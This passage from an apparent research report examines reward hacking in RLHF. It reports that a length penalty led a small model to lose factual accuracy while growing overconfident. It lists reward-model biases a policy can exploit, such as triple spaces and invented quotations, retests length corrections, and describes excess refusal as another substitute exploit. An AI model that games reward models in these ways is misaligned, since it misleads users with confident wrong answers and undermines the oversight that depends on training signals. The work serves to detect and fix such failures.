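Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO and a length penalty. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter version of the Skywork reward model, and the penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

They then measured answer length on ordinary requests and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They also had the model write its own answers to 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and state how likely each answer was to be right. Another language model checked the answers against the correct ones.

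| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty very likely caused the decline. Length and MMLU results alone would have made the penalty look successful.

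Lamparth and colleagues classify the strongest penalty as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new exploit. Earlier findings make this plausible. Language models often add qualifications when they are uncertain, which makes their answers longer, so a length penalty discourages those qualifications. According to Lamparth and colleagues' review, reward models also score otherwise identical answers higher when they express more confidence, and can rank a confident wrong answer above a correct but hedged one.

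However, most of the growth in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one. The drop in accuracy accounted for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and the rise in confidence for only 0.04. The policy may have lost accuracy for some reason other than a reward for confidence, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model scored the trained policy's more confident answers higher.

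They also did not count refusals. They think refusals are unlikely to have increased, partly because the checker compared answers with the correct ones. But a refusal would presumably count as a wrong answer, so this does not rule out an increase.

The size of the decline is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The smaller penalty's effect on accuracy could have been due to chance. The experiment measured true quality by factual accuracy on short questions. It included no human ratings, and people might have preferred the shorter answers to ordinary requests.

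When a fix replaces one exploit with another, the new one need not be confidence. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three other language models. GPT-4's ratings still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. The study gives examples of these refusals but does not compare how often they occur with and without the penalty.

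The reward model in the GRPO experiment had other biases that a policy could exploit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tested 17 features on it with edits that kept answer length the same. Ten features raised the reward model's score even though a language model judge disfavored them, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials.

### Two length corrections tested again

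Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's activations that distinguishes long from short answers to the same prompt, then remove it.

For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and five reward models each chose a best one before and after correction. On prompts from AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. By that measure, the correction worked almost perfectly. Best-of-64, however, compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is what matters:

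| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve subtracted | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
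| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates are length-controlled and compare the answers chosen with and without the correction. After the curve was removed, three reward models that had favored longer answers switched to favoring shorter ones, and RM-RB2 favored shorter answers more strongly than before.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, subtracting the curve had the opposite effect. All five within-prompt correlations were positive afterward, and four were larger than before. With RM-RB2, the share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

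This is probably because the curve also reflects differences between prompts. If prompts that need long answers tend to receive high rewards, the curve is too steep for comparing answers to the same prompt, so subtracting it penalizes length. If harder mathematics problems lead to longer solutions and lower rewards, the curve may slope downward, and subtracting it then rewards length.

Removing the direction brought all five within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval closer to zero, perhaps because the method learns from answers to the same prompt. The removal improved the win rate for four reward models but lowered it for RM-RB2. Two of the method's developers, Fein and Lamparth, led the retest, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

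Most changes in win rate are only a point or two, and length-controlled win rates can shift when answer length changes. The researchers used a single untuned setting for the curve. They also did not measure other features, so they cannot tell whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution. The clearest result is that a pooled correlation near zero can hide a stronger preference within prompts.

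### The evidence in published studies

In a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to show that a correction worked without a side effect. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence came from the retest. Twelve reported better policies but not how the other unwanted features had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the quality of a policy's answers changed.

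Any of those twelve fixes could still be a complete success, and a developer who cares only about human ratings may accept some side effects. But none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which changed along with length in the GRPO experiment.

Common benchmarks don't show whether a fix removed an exploit or moved it. RewardBench and RM-Bench test reward models on fixed answers, so SteerRM's gains on RM-Bench, for example, don't show what a policy would learn from the edited reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena evaluate a policy's own answers, but they measure which answers a judge or users prefer, not whether the policy has become more flattering or overconfident.

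### A procedure after a fix

The developer should keep the original reward model as a control. Using the same starting model and prompts, they either run best-of-n with each reward model or briefly train one policy against each. Best-of-n takes less compute, but a short training run is better for finding loops and other text that the starting model rarely writes.

Before the comparison, the developer checks how much the rewards vary among answers to the same prompt. If the fix halved their standard deviation, halving the KL penalty coefficient β keeps optimization about equally strong. GRPO already divides by the standard deviation within each group, so multiplying all rewards by the same factor has no effect there.

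Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models of different origins, since a fix that works for one may fail for another. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For the exploits covered here, the developer should also track formatting and run the tests for broken text.

Measuring quality again after a fix requires new prompts and new human ratings. Some of the prompts should have known answers, because confident writing can mislead raters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text.

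If quality falls, the developer repeats the test at a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction's strength. If any of these improves on the original policy, the full correction was too strong. If they all make the answers worse, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as a reward for necessary detail.

In the invented run, the developer has already trained a suitable control, the repeat of the original procedure with a new seed. They compare it with the two-head policy on 500 ordinary prompts and 1,000 factual questions:

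| Measure | Repeat of the original | Two-head reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human win rate against the SFT model | 43% | 56% |
| Average length in words | 322 | 215 |
| Contains a list | 70% | 74% |
| Contains a loop | 2% | 1% |
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 71% | 70% |
| Average stated confidence on those questions | 78% | 85% |

The differences in lists, loops, sycophancy and accuracy are small and could be due to chance. Confidence rose by seven points without any gain in accuracy, and that rise is too large to be chance, at least for these two policies. Judged by the human ratings, the fix worked but had a side effect. Training each policy with another seed would show whether the rise in confidence is typical.

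To test whether the reward model favors confidence, an editor adds an honest 20-word caveat to each of 200 answers that sound more certain than they should. The caveats lower the two-head model's quality score by 0.12 on average, but the original reward model's score by only 0.03. The original model already penalized caveats, but it also added about 0.09 for the extra words, which hid most of the penalty until the fix removed the reward for length.

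The developer can now collect comparisons between careful and overconfident answers and retrain the reward model on them. Retraining is another fix, so the developer has to repeat the same measurements afterward.

A policy can still move to another exploit when the developer corrects several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues stress that even a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel", so the policy may have moved to a feature that nobody listed. Averages can also hide a change, for example if the policy becomes overconfident about medicine and too hesitant about history. The developer should also read a random sample of answers from before and after the fix, without knowing which policy wrote each one, and add any new pattern to the list before the next run.
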